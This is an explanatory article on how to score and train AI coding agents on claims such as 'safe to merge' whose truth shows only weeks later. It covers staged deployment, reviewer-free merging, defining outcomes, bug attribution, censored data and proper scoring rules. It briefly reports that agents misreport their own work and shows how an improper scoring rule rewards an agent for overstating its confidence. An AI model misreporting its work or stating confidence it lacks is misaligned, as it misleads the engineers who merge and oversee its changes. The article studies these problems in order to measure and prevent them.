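# AI agents' claims about future consequences: scoring and training on outcomes that arrive late

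## What is a claim about future consequences, and why can it not be checked when it is made?

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands, edit code and submit the result. *Below the Stopwatch* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and colleagues, 2026) counts 7,685,281 pull requests by six agents in the latest release of AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests. (A pull request is GitHub's name for a proposed change to a shared codebase. Engineers at Meta call it a diff.) Agents usually send a written report with the change, and the report often says what will happen once the change is in use, such as that it won't break anything, that it will make the page load faster, or that it is safe to merge. These are predictive claims. Only later events can show whether they are true, which is a problem for anyone who has to act on one and a bigger problem for anyone who wants to train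 a model to make them well.

Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy up the function its web service uses to read dates from customer records. The agent rewrites the function, runs the test suite and reports "all tests pass, safe to merge". On the 9th of the month, an engineer merges the change into the shared codebase and it goes live. No problems appear for three weeks. On the 30th, the monthly export job runs for the first time since the merge and crashes on a date in an old format that no test contained.

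The agent's report contains two claims. One of them, "All tests pass," is about something that has already happened. The test run left a log, and anyone who doubts the log can rerun the tests in minutes. The claim may still be false, because agents do misreport their own work. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) examines one form of this, descriptions that do not match the code. But such a mismatch exists as soon as the description is written, and a reader can find it by comparing the description with the code.

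"Safe to merge" is a claim about the weeks ahead, so on the 9th the events that would make it true (what philosophers call its truth-maker) have not happened yet. The bug was already in the code, and a sharp reviewer could have spotted the missing case. But it caused a failure only because the company still held records in the old format, the export job still ran, and nobody had replaced the function in the meantime. Had any of that been different, the same code might have run harmlessly for years. Evidence available on the 9th can count heavily against the claim, but establishing that it is true takes three weeks (or three months) in which nothing breaks.

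### Four kinds of predictive claim

It helps to sort these claims by what would settle them.

"This will not break the deployment" is a claim that no failure will occur. A single failure refutes it, but evidence for it grows only as days pass without one. Someone has to decide beforehand which events count as failures and how long to watch for them.

"This will cut latency by 20%" is a claim about an effect, latency being the time a user waits for a response. A measurement can settle it, but agents seldom measure. Of the 1,343 performance pull requests that Sehgal and colleagues examined, 57.3% offered only reasoning or no evidence, and 31.4% stated the size of the effect. Passing tests don't help much, since a slow function and a fast one can return the same answer. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case, in which the agent Devin reported cutting a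 function's run time in the scheduling software cal.com from about 6 seconds to about 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a tighter time limit for the new test, another approved the change, and it was merged after 1.1 hours without anyone reporting a second measurement. When Qi and colleagues re-ran 30 merged performance fixes by agents, 18 delivered the claimed improvement, 3 improved performance by less than claimed, and 9 showed no significant gain or made performance worse.

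Sehgal and colleagues found worse results on 82 pull requests, both merged and unmerged. With the changes, 32 ran faster, 28 showed no clear change and 22 ran slower. A second agent wrote the workloads without seeing the claim, so the claim could not influence them, but they may not resemble real use. One change, which switched a photo program to ready-made thumbnails, ran eleven times slower on a workload that kept 500 unrelated files in the thumbnail folder. No benchmark can show on the day of the merge whether users' folders look like that. Benchmarks can therefore check part of a claim about a change's effects early, but the rest has to be checked in production.

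"Existing clients will keep working" is a compatibility claim, where clients are the other programs that call this one. Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, define a breaking change as one that violates backward compatibility and disrupts existing usage. They searched Python code for 17 patterns that tend to cause this, such as the removal of a public function, and found potential breaks in 11.3% of agents' pull requests and 21.2% of humans'. These breaks are only potential because renaming a function does no harm if nobody calls it, and Ferdous and colleagues concede that some of the functions they flagged may have no users. A change can also leave every name and parameter intact and still break a client, as happened with the date function and the export job. The claim is tested when the clients next call the program, and the agent often doesn't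 know which clients exist.

The remaining claim, the bare approval "safe to merge", is the hardest to hold anyone to because it combines a probability of failure with a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the agent puts the chance of failure at p, a failure would do damage L, and merging now is worth B. Merging makes sense when p × L is less than B, so p must be below B/L. If B is one hour of an engineer's time and L is 100 hours, the threshold is 1%. If L is 1,000 hours, it is 0.1%. An agent that reports "safe" has placed p under some threshold and disclosed neither number. When the export job crashes, nobody can tell whether the agent misjudged the odds or judged them well and accepted a risk the company would have refused. Stating the probability would separate the agent's estimate from its judgement about acceptable risk, and a scoring rule could then be applied to the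 estimate.

### How a change reaches its users

Evidence about a change arrives in instalments. AWS (2021), Amazon's cloud business, set out its own procedure in comments to the US standards agency NIST, reprinting a 2020 article by its engineer Clare Liguori. A colleague first reviews the change, and this is the last point at which a person approves it. Some teams give the reviewer a checklist, and a surprising amount of it asks for predictions. One item reads: "Can this change be deployed to Prod without triggering any alarms?" ("Prod" is production, the live system.)

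The merge starts an automated pipeline that compiles the code and runs unit tests, which check small pieces of it against stand-ins for outside services. The pipeline then installs the new version in a series of test environments, where integration tests call real services. Many other teams run their tests before the merge, as in the date function example. Either way, the evidence up to this point comes mostly from inputs that somebody thought to try.

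The pipeline then releases the new code to real users in stages. It starts with "one box", a single machine or a small slice of capacity that typically serves at most ten percent of requests in its area, and waits at least an hour. Next it releases the code to one quiet Region (AWS's term for a geographical cluster of data centres), waits at least 12 hours, and moves on to a busy Region and then to larger and larger groups of Regions. If error rates or response times set off an alarm, the pipeline automatically restores the previous version. It waits between stages because some faults are what Liguori calls "slow burning". The whole release takes four or five business days.

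Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of its handbook for reliability engineers, explains that teams release software in stages because test environments never match production exactly and some defects appear only under real traffic. In Google's experience, most incidents begin with a push of new code or configuration.

The date function would get through all of this. About a week after the merge, every Region would be running it, no alarm would have gone off, and the export job would still be two weeks away. Google had a similar failure in 2025. According to the incident report that Willison (2025) quotes, engineers added a quota check to a system called Service Control on May 29. They rolled the code out region by region, but the part that later failed "was never exercised during this rollout", because only a certain kind of policy change could trigger it. That policy change came on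 June 12, and requests to Google Cloud and Google Workspace began to fail. ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* describes tens of thousands of reports on outage trackers about Google Cloud, Spotify, Discord and other services.

In that case, two weeks without failures were weak evidence that the release was safe, because nothing had run the faulty code. Waiting helps mainly because it gives the code more chances to run. AWS's pipelines partly account for this. A team can require, for example, at least 100 requests to a particular function before the release moves on, however many hours have passed.

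### Merging without a human reader

Until recently, a person reviewed the agent's claim before the merge, but that is no longer a safe assumption. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, 2026) describes a repository at the web-hosting company Vercel that receives over 400 pull requests a week. An agent reviews and merges 58% of them with no human reviewer, and the average time to merge has fallen from 29 hours to 10.9.

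A classifier built on Google's Gemini model reads each change with its title and description. It must copy out relevant lines of the code, then give a rationale, and then label the change LOW or HIGH. Changes to areas such as authentication, payments and security count as HIGH and go to a person. Styling, documentation and refactors (rewrites meant to leave behaviour unchanged) count as LOW, and the system approves them. The tidied date function could well have been labelled LOW.

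A LOW label approves the code without giving a probability, and the threshold for approval is built into the label. Vercel tuned the classifier to err towards HIGH, reasoning that a false HIGH causes one needless review while a false LOW lets risky code ship unread. That is a sensible judgement about B and L, but the label doesn't show it.

Vercel introduced the system in three phases: labels that had no effect, then labels with visible reasons that engineers could dispute, then automatic approval. It set stopping conditions in advance, including a rate of reverts (later changes that undo earlier ones) above three times the usual 1.7%. Engineers reverted none of the 671 LOW changes that skipped review, which puts the underlying rate below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. They reverted 2 of the 513 LOW changes that still received a review. The one rollback tied to an incident involved a change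 that the classifier had marked HIGH and a human had approved.

Still, the comparison is imperfect. Engineers could request a review at any time, so the changes they felt uneasy about may have ended up in the reviewed group. A count of reverts also misses any fault that someone fixes with a new change, which is quite likely how the company in the running case would deal with the 30th. Vercel continues to track reverts and rollbacks every week, which eventually provides the evidence the label lacked.

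Like Vercel, other companies let some code changes merge without human review. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that over 19% are approved with no human reviewer. Merged code at Intercom reaches production in 12 minutes on average. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a language model that decides whether a diff can land without a person reading it.

### Why training wants its answer at once

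If claims like these decide merges, the obvious wish is to train agents on how the claims turn out. The usual tool is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. The model is the policy, written π: a rule that takes in what the model has observed and gives a probability for each possible next action. A rollout, written τ, is one complete recorded attempt, from reading the task to the final report. A reward R(τ) grades the attempt with a number, for example 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. A policy-gradient update then adjusts the model's parameters θ so as to raise the expected reward J. In its simplest form, called REINFORCE, the direction of the adjustment is

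∇J = E[ Σₜ R(τ) · ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

where aₜ is the action at step t, sₜ is the situation the model faced, and E is the average over rollouts. Put loosely, actions from well-rewarded attempts become more likely.

"Well-rewarded" needs a standard of comparison. In group-relative training the model makes several attempts at the same task and the standard is their average. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of the field, writes the advantage of attempt i in a group of G as

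Aᵢ = R(τᵢ) − (1/G) Σⱼ R(τⱼ)

and this number takes the place of R(τ) in the update. Suppose the agent tries the date task four times and three attempts pass the tests. The average reward is 0.75, so each passing attempt gets +0.25 and the failing one gets −0.75. Every token in an attempt receives the same number, including the tokens that spell "safe to merge". Now suppose all four pass, but two of them mishandle the old date format. All four advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing about the one difference that will matter on the 30th.

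The outcome on the 30th is hard to use as a reward because training happens in a loop. The model makes a batch of attempts, gets its rewards, changes, and makes the next batch as a slightly different model. A three-week wait before each of 100 updates adds up to nearly six years. If training continues without the wait, the model will have changed many times before the first result arrives, and that result will concern attempts the current model might no longer make. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) observes that, for this reason, training on automatically checkable rewards has stayed with tasks such as mathematics and programming, where attempts can be checked immediately. Its method for forecasts of world events is to train on events that have already resolved while hiding from the model everything published after the forecast date.

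Three weeks is a long delay in clock time but can be a very short one when counted in steps. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures delay as the number of steps between an influential action and its outcome, and gives two reasons why an outcome may come late. Sometimes success requires further actions, as when an agent must pick up a key long before it reaches the door. In other cases the outcome only becomes visible later, and the agent's actions in between have little influence on it.

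"Safe to merge" is a claim whose outcome becomes visible late. It is the last thing the agent writes, so its outcome is only one step away, even though that step lasts three weeks. Earlier coding decisions can be many steps from the final report, even if the whole attempt is over within an hour. Zhang cites one set-up in which agents averaged about 64 turns per software task, so a poor choice at turn 3 may be followed by sixty more decisions before the report. The standard discount in reinforcement learning shrinks a reward by a factor γ for every step it lies ahead, however long each step takes. With γ at 0.99, a reward one step away keeps 99% of its value even if that step takes three weeks, while a reward 64 steps away keeps about 53%.

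The two delays cause different problems. When an outcome takes a long time to arrive, training has to wait for it and then uses attempts made by an outdated model. When an agent makes many decisions before the outcome, it is hard to tell which one caused it, and getting the outcome sooner would not fix that. An agent that keeps running the service after the 9th and merges forty more changes before the export job crashes faces both problems.

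## What counts as the outcome, and how long must one wait for it?

The claim "this will not break the deployment" leaves open what would make it false. Before anyone can score the claim or train a model on it, someone has to turn it into a question with a fixed set of answers and a rule for choosing between them. It is best to write the rule before the result is known, because afterwards everyone involved has a reason to prefer one reading.

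### Turning the claim into a question

An engineer merged the agent's rewrite of the date function on the 9th, and the monthly export job crashed on the 30th. Judging whether the change broke the deployment takes several decisions.

What counts as the outcome depends on the event. In a claim about whether a release will break something, "break" could mean that the service goes down, that it slows down, that a few customers see a wrong date, or only that an engineer has to revise the code. A company that grades its incidents by severity can use its own scale and count, say, any incident of grade 2 or worse and any rollback of the release. The event should leave a dated record so that the answer doesn't depend on people's memory.

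The outcome also depends on which system the question is about. The agent edited a web service, but the crash happened in the export job, a separate program that calls the same function. If the question covers only the web service, nothing broke. Hesamolhokama, Beyrami Aghbash and colleagues (2026), in *KG-Commit*, give another example of damage far from the edit. A change moves a file called Config.java to another package without altering its contents, and the build fails because another file, which the change never touches, still looks for Config.java in the old place. The question therefore has to cover the programs that depend on the changed code.

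The outcome also depends on the observation window. The crash came 21 days after the merge, so the claim is true with a 14-day window and false with a 30-day one. Days are also a crude measure of how much the code has been used. The company could instead end the window once the export job has run twice, much as AWS's pipelines can require 100 requests before a release moves on.

The rule for assigning blame is harder. Suppose a colleague changed the export job's memory settings on the 15th. To find the cause of the crash, an engineer can restore the old date function, rerun the export on the same records and see whether it still crashes. This works when one change is enough to cause the failure. Google's 2025 outage needed both the new quota check and the later policy change, so whoever writes the rule must decide whether to blame a change that was necessary but not sufficient. If the claim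 was "safe to merge", the rule probably should blame such a change, because later policy changes are routine in such a system.

Somebody then has to apply the rule, preferably not the agent that made the claim. Some questions should be void. If an engineer deletes the date function on the 12th for unrelated reasons, the export never runs the new code, and the company learns almost nothing about the claim. But if engineers tend to replace code that worries them, faults will be more common among the void questions, and the remaining ones will make the agent look better than it is.

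The full question might read: "Within 30 days of the merge, and after at least one run of the monthly export, will the web service or any program that calls the date function have an incident of grade 2 or worse that would not have happened without this change? The incident reviewer decides. The question is void if someone replaces the function before the export has run." This is much longer than "safe to merge", but two people who disagree about the change can now agree on what would settle it.

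*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) applies a rule of this kind to thousands of changes to measure how often someone has to fix an agent's pull request after the merge. A later pull request counts as a candidate fix if it merges in the same repository within 30 days, has the label "fix", and edits at least one of the same files, ignoring files such as changelogs that nearly every change touches. A judge then reads both pull requests and decides whether the later one repairs a problem the earlier one introduced.

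That last step, reading the evidence, cleared about four in five of the pull requests that looked faulty. Of 4,505 agent pull requests, 22.9% had a candidate fix and 4.5% had a verified one. The judging is imperfect. Two human annotators agreed on 45 of 50 pairs. A language model did most of the labelling, and when one of the annotators rechecked a sample, 90% of the fixes it had confirmed held up. The rule also misses faults whose fixes share no file with the agent's change. If an engineer in a hurry on the 30th patched the export job and left the date function alone, the claim would wrongly resolve as true.

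### Why a merge is not the outcome

The merge itself is much easier to collect, because it often comes within hours and GitHub records it. But a merge shows what a reviewer believed about the change at the time, and the reviewer may be another agent, as happens at Vercel.

In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) examined 1,210 merged pull requests that agents wrote to fix bugs in Python projects. They ran SonarQube, a program that scans code for suspicious patterns, on each project before and after the merge. New issues appeared in 13.2% of the changes by OpenAI's Codex and in 20.8% to 26.0% of those by Copilot, Cursor and Devin. Most concerned style or maintainability, but SonarQube classed 48 as bugs and gave 41 of those its highest severity. The most common bug was a function call with the wrong number of arguments, which can crash a Python program when it reaches that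 line. The study has no human baseline, and a scanner's warning doesn't mean the code failed in production, but the results show that reviewers merge changes with visible faults.

A rejected pull request doesn't reliably show that the agent failed, either. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite earlier work in which only 35.7% of rejected agent pull requests reflected a clear failure by the agent. A pull request may also be rejected because somebody else solved the problem first.

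### Reverts, incidents, fixes and rewrites

The outcome closest to what "break the deployment" means is an incident that a reviewer has traced to the change. Such incidents are rare, and companies seldom publish them. Vercel's trial of automatic approval produced only one rollback tied to an incident. An incident count also misses faults whose damage goes unnoticed, such as wrong totals in a report that nobody checks.

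Reverts are more common and are visible in public repositories. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) looked for them in the 90 days after each merge and found them for 11.5% of human pull requests, 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of Devin's. Kraishan checked later commits (saved changes in a repository's history) to the file that each pull request changed most, and flagged those whose message reads like a revert. Kraishan acknowledges that this misses silent rewrites, where an engineer replaces the bad code without calling it a revert. The method may also pick up reverts of someone else's work on the same file, which could partly explain why the rates are so far above the 1.7% that Vercel regards as usual.

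Using later bug fixes as the outcome identifies faults that engineers repair without reverting the original change, but only if someone notices the fault and describes the repair as a fix. It would probably identify the fault in the date function.

Researchers can also track whether anyone has modified the new lines. This outcome is the easiest to measure at scale, but it is the least direct test of the claim. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) treats a modification as neutral, because people also change code to add features or to keep up with changes elsewhere. It classes 35.6% of the commits that modified agents' code as bug fixes and 38.3% as improvements or new features. Lines can also survive for years because nobody runs them.

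The choice of outcome can reverse a comparison. The studies in this table all draw on the AIDev dataset but select different repositories from it.

| Outcome | Period after merge | Agents | Humans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified fix | 30 days | 3.7% | 2.3% | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues |
| Candidate fix | 30 days | 20.9% | 14.7% | Takerngsaksiri and colleagues |
| Revert | 90 days | 6.1% (Codex) to 14.5% (Devin) | 11.5% | Kraishan |
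| Line modified or deleted | at least 5 months | 28.0% | 34.5% | Rahman and colleagues |

Agents look worse than humans by the number of fixes but better by the number of modified lines. Xia and Miller (2026) found a similar split within one study, *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, which followed the lines added to 182 repositories over about a year. Agents' lines were changed or removed at about the same overall rate as human lines, but their rate of corrective changes (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts) was 46% higher. The corrective changes are the relevant ones for judging whether "safe to merge" came true.

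### Tracing a bug back to the change that caused it

A bug fix shows that some earlier change was faulty, but usually not which one. The standard method for finding it is the SZZ algorithm, which Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller published in 2005. It works backwards:

1. Find a commit that fixes a bug, originally by matching the commit history against the project's list of bug reports.
2. List the lines that the fix deleted or altered.
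3. For each of these lines, look up the commit that last touched it. The version-control program Git has a command for this, called "blame".
4. Discard commits made after the bug report, since they can't have caused it. The remaining commits are the suspects.

The idea is that the lines a fix removes are the lines that caused the bug. This may not hold for the date function. If the engineer corrects the line that reads the date, Git correctly points to the agent's commit. If the engineer adds two new lines for the old format and deletes nothing, the algorithm has no line to look up and returns no suspect. If the engineer patches the export job, Git points to whoever last edited that part of the job. If a colleague re-indented the date function on the 20th, Git may point to the colleague. The same bug can count against the agent, nobody, or one of two innocent people, depending on how the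 engineer repaired it and how the code changed before the repair.

Linux data can be used to measure how often this goes wrong. Since October 2013, Linux developers have labelled bug fixes with the commit that caused the bug. Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating SZZ Implementations*, collected 76,046 pairs of bug-fixing and bug-causing commits and ran six versions of SZZ on them. Precision (the share of flagged commits that had caused the bug) and recall (the share of bug-causing commits that the algorithm found) both lay between 0.40 and 0.60. In 17.47% of cases the method could not work, mostly because the fix removed no lines. Over 13% of the bug-causing commits had no file in common with the fix.

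These errors end up in training data. Researchers who build datasets of faulty changes commonly label the commits that SZZ flags "buggy" and all others "clean", as *IRJIT* (Sahar, Bangash and colleagues, 2022) does. A faulty change that SZZ misses is therefore labelled clean. At a precision of about 0.5, roughly half of the changes labelled buggy are not faulty.

Language models have greatly improved the search for the commit that introduced a bug. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (Risse and Böhme, 2026) reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.81 for its agent on the Linux data, compared with 0.54 for the original algorithm and 0.64 for the best method of 2025. The agent turns the description of the fix into short search strings, looks for them in the history of the affected files, and reads what it finds. An earlier version did just as well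 on fixes published after the model's training data ended, which suggests that the model wasn't recalling answers from training. Results elsewhere are weaker, and that earlier version scored 0.60 on a set of bugs from Apache projects. *AgentSZZ* (Lyu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar agent, with the largest gains in cases where Git's blame command fails because the fix and the fault are in different files.

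An overall score doesn't show which kinds of history a tool gets wrong. *SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) therefore generates artificial repositories, 279 so far, in which the commit that introduced the bug is known. Each repository tests a particular difficulty. A company that wants to use such a tool to resolve its agents' claims would benefit from running a similar test first. It could also ask whoever fixes a bug to record which change caused it, as the Linux developers do, since that person usually knows.

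### How far the measurement decides the verdict

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, measured how a study's result changes when many of these choices vary together. They returned to the code from their earlier study, 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 repositories, and asked again whether people modify agents' code sooner than human code. They identified nine choices that any such study has to make, including how to follow a line when it moves, whether a renamed variable counts as a modification, and how long to keep watching. They then ran the analysis with 88 combinations of these choices, which they call specifications.

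For agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, almost every specification showed people modifying the agents' code later than human code, though the size of the difference varied. For Devin, which works more autonomously, the result depended on the specification. When Rahman and colleagues compared code across repositories and treated every line as an independent observation, 15 of 22 specifications found that people modified Devin's code sooner than human code. When they accounted for lines in the same repository tending to change together, only 3 of the 22 did, no more than when they shuffled the labels at random. When they compared Devin's code only with human code from the same repository, no specification found a difference.

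Lines are not independent because one commit can change thousands of them. Suppose a team reformats a 10,000-line file that an agent wrote. The team made one decision, but an analysis that treats the lines as independent counts it as 10,000 pieces of evidence against the agent. Statisticians correct for this by clustering the standard errors by repository, which treats each repository as the independent unit. Large pull requests can also skew averages. In their earlier study, Rahman and colleagues imagine 100 pull requests, of which one adds 10,000 lines that somebody soon reformats and the other 99 add ten lines each that nobody touches. In that example, 91% of the lines were modified, but they came from only 1% of the pull requests.

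Small errors in labelling can matter just as much. The earlier study sorted commits by keyword, using "auth" as one of the keywords for security work. When the program also searched inside longer words, it found "auth" in "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to their commits, and the measured share of preventive work on agents' code rose from 3.9% to 29.7%. In the newer study, language models agreed with human labels about as well as two people agree with each other, while keyword rules did much worse. Rahman and colleagues also re-ran the designs of five published studies on their own data and could change each result by altering a single choice. For example, Xia and Miller's finding about corrective changes depended on how one classifies a commit's purpose.

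Some of the nine choices, such as the window and the definition of a modification, determine how an individual claim resolves, and a company can settle them by writing them into the question. Clustering doesn't change any individual outcome, but it changes how much evidence the outcomes provide together. For example, 5,000 resolved claims from three repositories provide much less evidence for comparing two agents than 5,000 independent claims would.

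### The wait for a trustworthy label

Research on software defect prediction gives some idea of how long a question must stay open, however well it is worded. Models in this field flag risky commits as they arrive, but a trustworthy label for each prediction comes later, after a delay called verification latency. In *Class Imbalance Evolution and Verification Latency in Just-in-Time Software Defect Prediction*, Cabral, Minku and colleagues studied how long it takes to find defects. The delays ranged from one day to over 11 years, with medians mostly close to 90 days or below, according to *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (Chitsazian, Sedighian Kashi and Nikanjam, 2023). Cabral and colleagues consider a 90-day wait a good compromise, and others have adopted it. A commit counts as clean if nobody has found a defect in it by then.

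In the process Sahar and colleagues describe, a commit gets the label "buggy" as soon as someone links a defect to it. If no one has done so when the waiting time ends, the commit gets the label "clean", which may change if a defect turns up later. A success label therefore always comes late and stays provisional.

If the median delay in finding a fault is 90 days, the 90-day rule misses half of the faults that people eventually find and marks the changes containing them as clean. The measured delays are probably also too short, because they leave out faults that nobody had found when the study ended.

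Counting silence as success can make the failure rate look much too low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 4% of an agent's changes are faulty, and that the time until someone discovers a fault follows an exponential distribution with a median of 90 days. The share of faults discovered after t days is then 1 − 2^(−t/90), which is about 21% after 30 days. Out of 1,000 changes, 40 are faulty. By day 30, about 8 of these have been discovered and about 32 are still hidden among the 992 changes with no discovered fault. Counting all 992 as successes gives a failure rate of 0.8%, a fifth of the true rate. A change with no discovered fault after 30 days still has a 3.2% chance of being faulty (32 out of 992), only a little less than the 4% it started with.

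| Days since merge | Faults discovered | Failure rate if silence counts as success | Chance that a silent change is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21% | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 90 | 50% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 180 | 75% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 365 | 94% | 3.8% | 0.25% |

An agent trained on the 30-day labels would learn to state 99.2% confidence where 96% is correct, and it would appear perfectly calibrated on those labels.

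However, if the claim was "no failure will come to light within 30 days", then 0.8% is the right answer and no label is wrong. It is an error only when treated as an answer to "is this change faulty?". A short window gives quick and accurate labels for the narrower claim, and a company may decide that is all it needs.

The exponential distribution is also a convenient assumption. With a median of 90 days, it implies that about a quarter of the faults found in the first 30 days would be found in the first week. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that half of the fixes in the first 30 days came in the first week. Fixing a fault is not quite the same event as finding it, but this suggests that many faults are found almost at once and the rest take much longer than one would expect from the early ones.

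### Using the cases that are still open

Statisticians call an observation censored when it ends before the event has happened. A change merged ten days ago that has caused no trouble is censored at ten days. The simplest response is to drop such cases. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did this for their main figures, leaving out every pull request merged less than 30 days before their data ended. This reduced their sample by a third, from 6,774 pull requests to 4,505, and removed more than half of the 130 pull requests by Claude Code.

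Survival analysis keeps the open cases and uses each for as long as it was under observation. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, divides time into steps, calculates the share of cases under observation that survive each step, and multiplies the shares. Suppose a company has watched 100 changes for 60 days and another 100 for only 30. In the first 30 days, 4 of the 200 fail (2 in each group), so 98% survive. From day 31 to day 60, only the 98 survivors of the older group are under observation, and 2 of them fail, so 98% survive this step too. The estimated chance of failure within 60 days is 1 − 0.98 × 0.98, or 4%. Dividing all 6 failures by all 200 changes would have given 3%.

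Kaplan–Meier estimation assumes that recent cases will turn out like older ones. In the comparison with human pull requests, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found verified fixes for 3.7% of the agents' fully observed merges. The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which also included recent merges, was 4.5%. If recent merges behaved like older ones, the two figures should be close. The gap may be due to chance, or the later merges may have needed fixes more often.

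Some changes also drop out because their lines are rewritten for another purpose. If someone rewrites the date function on the 20th to add a feature, the rewrite removes the old bug, which can then never cause a crash. Xia and Miller handle this with a competing-risks model, which treats removal for one purpose as an event that rules out removal for another. The model estimates how many lines are eventually corrected, given that many are removed first for other reasons.

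For training a model on individual changes, online advertising offers a more direct approach. An advertiser wants to predict whether a person who clicks on an advertisement will go on to buy something, and the purchase may come weeks later. A click without a purchase is thus in the same position as a merge without a failure. Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, describe the delayed-feedback model that Chapelle developed for this problem. It has two parts, which learn together. One estimates p, the probability that the event will ever happen, and the other estimates λ, the rate at which it arrives if it is going to happen. Applied to code, a change that failed after d days contributes the probability

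p · λ · e^(−λd)

and a change that has been silent for t days contributes

(1 − p) + p · e^(−λt).

If no fault has been reported, either the change is sound or it is faulty and nobody has noticed yet. The second expression covers both cases. Training adjusts p and λ for each kind of change to make the observed record as probable as possible. After training, the part that estimates the delay can be discarded.

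The weak point is that early data can hardly distinguish many slow faults from a few fast ones. In the example above, 4% of changes were faulty, with a median delay of 90 days. If 2% were faulty with a median delay of 39 days, the early results would be nearly the same, with about 3 in 1,000 changes failing by day 10 and about 8 by day 30. A month of data from 1,000 changes would not reveal the difference, so the model's estimate depends on the assumed shape of the delay. Yasui and Kato (2022), in *Learning Classifiers under Delayed Feedback with a Time Window Assumption*, avoid such models because of their poor results in practice. Ktena and colleagues found that the delayed-feedback method did best when they used a simple model on a public dataset. When they used a neural network on Twitter's data, it did worse than all three methods they proposed.

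Label correction needs no formula for the delay. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction*, train a second model to estimate w, the probability that a case which is silent so far will still turn out positive. The main model then learns from each silent case as if it were a fraction w of a failure and a fraction 1 − w of a success:

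loss = w · (loss if it fails) + (1 − w) · (loss if it succeeds).

In the example, w is 3.2% after 30 days. The 8 visible failures plus 3.2% of the 992 silent changes make 40, the true number. Wang and colleagues prove that whenever w is correct, the expected loss is the same as it would be with the true labels.

They learn w by pretending that the data ended earlier than it did. On June 1, a company could go back to its records as they stood on March 1, collect the changes that were silent then, and see which had failed by June. Those changes, along with how long each had been silent by March 1, are the training data for the second model. Faults that appear only after June still count as successes, so the correction is incomplete, and it goes wrong if the faults of spring differ from those of summer. Yasui and Kato correct recent labels with older, fully observed cases in a similar way, and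 they state that for a given kind of case, the chance that the label arrives within a given time must stay the same from one period to the next. A company can reconstruct what a label was at any earlier date if it stores when each event happened, as they also point out, but not if it stores only "clean" or "buggy".

### Wrong labels or stale ones

All of this is meant to soften what Wang and colleagues describe as a trade-off between the freshness of a model and the correctness of its labels. Last week's changes have mostly provisional labels, but waiting until the labels are reliable means training on changes from months ago, when the codebase and the agent were different.

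How much harm a delay does depends on how fast things change. At Twitter, where new advertising campaigns start every hour, Ktena and colleagues found that delaying the model's updates by even five minutes could be very damaging. Defect prediction models stay useful for longer, though Sahar and colleagues cite a finding that they typically lose their power after a year. Coding agents probably change at a rate somewhere between the two. In the first study by Rahman and colleagues, people modified Devin's code at about the same rate as human code over the whole period, but among pull requests merged after mid-May 2025 the rate was 39% lower. The later study casts some doubt on comparisons this fine. If an agent's record can shift that much within a few months, 90-day labels describe a somewhat different agent from the one now making claims.

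The methods from advertising also assume that every recorded event is real, and correct only for events that have not arrived yet. That is reasonable for purchases, but a recorded software failure may be blamed on the wrong change, which happens about half the time with the original SZZ algorithm. Label correction does not fix these errors. Waiting longer probably makes them more common, because the same lines continue to be edited and Git may point to a later commit instead of the one that caused the failure.

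## How can a claim be scored so that honesty pays?

Once a company has turned "safe to merge" into a question with a fixed window and a rule for blame, the agent can answer with a probability, such as a 97% chance that the change causes no incident within 30 days. When the outcome is known, a formula scores the probability against it. A model trained on these scores will learn to state whatever probability scores best, which under some formulas differs from the probability its evidence supports.

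### Proper scoring rules

Let p be the probability the agent actually assigns to the claim coming true, and q the probability it reports. The outcome x is 1 if the claim comes true and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the score is a penalty, so lower is better. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a lower expected penalty than the honest one, q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) gives short proofs that the two most common rules are strictly proper.

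One of these is the Brier score, (q − x)². The claim comes true with probability p, so the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

Multiplying out the left side gives p − 2pq + q², and adding and subtracting p² turns this into p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term doesn't depend on the report. The second is zero when the report is honest and positive otherwise. An agent that is 80% sure expects a penalty of 0.16 if it reports 80% and 0.20 if it reports 100%.

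The squaring is essential. If the penalty is the absolute error, |q − x|, its expected value is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p).

This expected penalty is linear in q, so it is always lowest at q = 0 or q = 1. The agent that is 80% sure now expects a penalty of 0.32 for reporting 0.8 and 0.20 for reporting 1. To minimize this penalty, it should report 1 whenever p is above one half and 0 whenever p is below.

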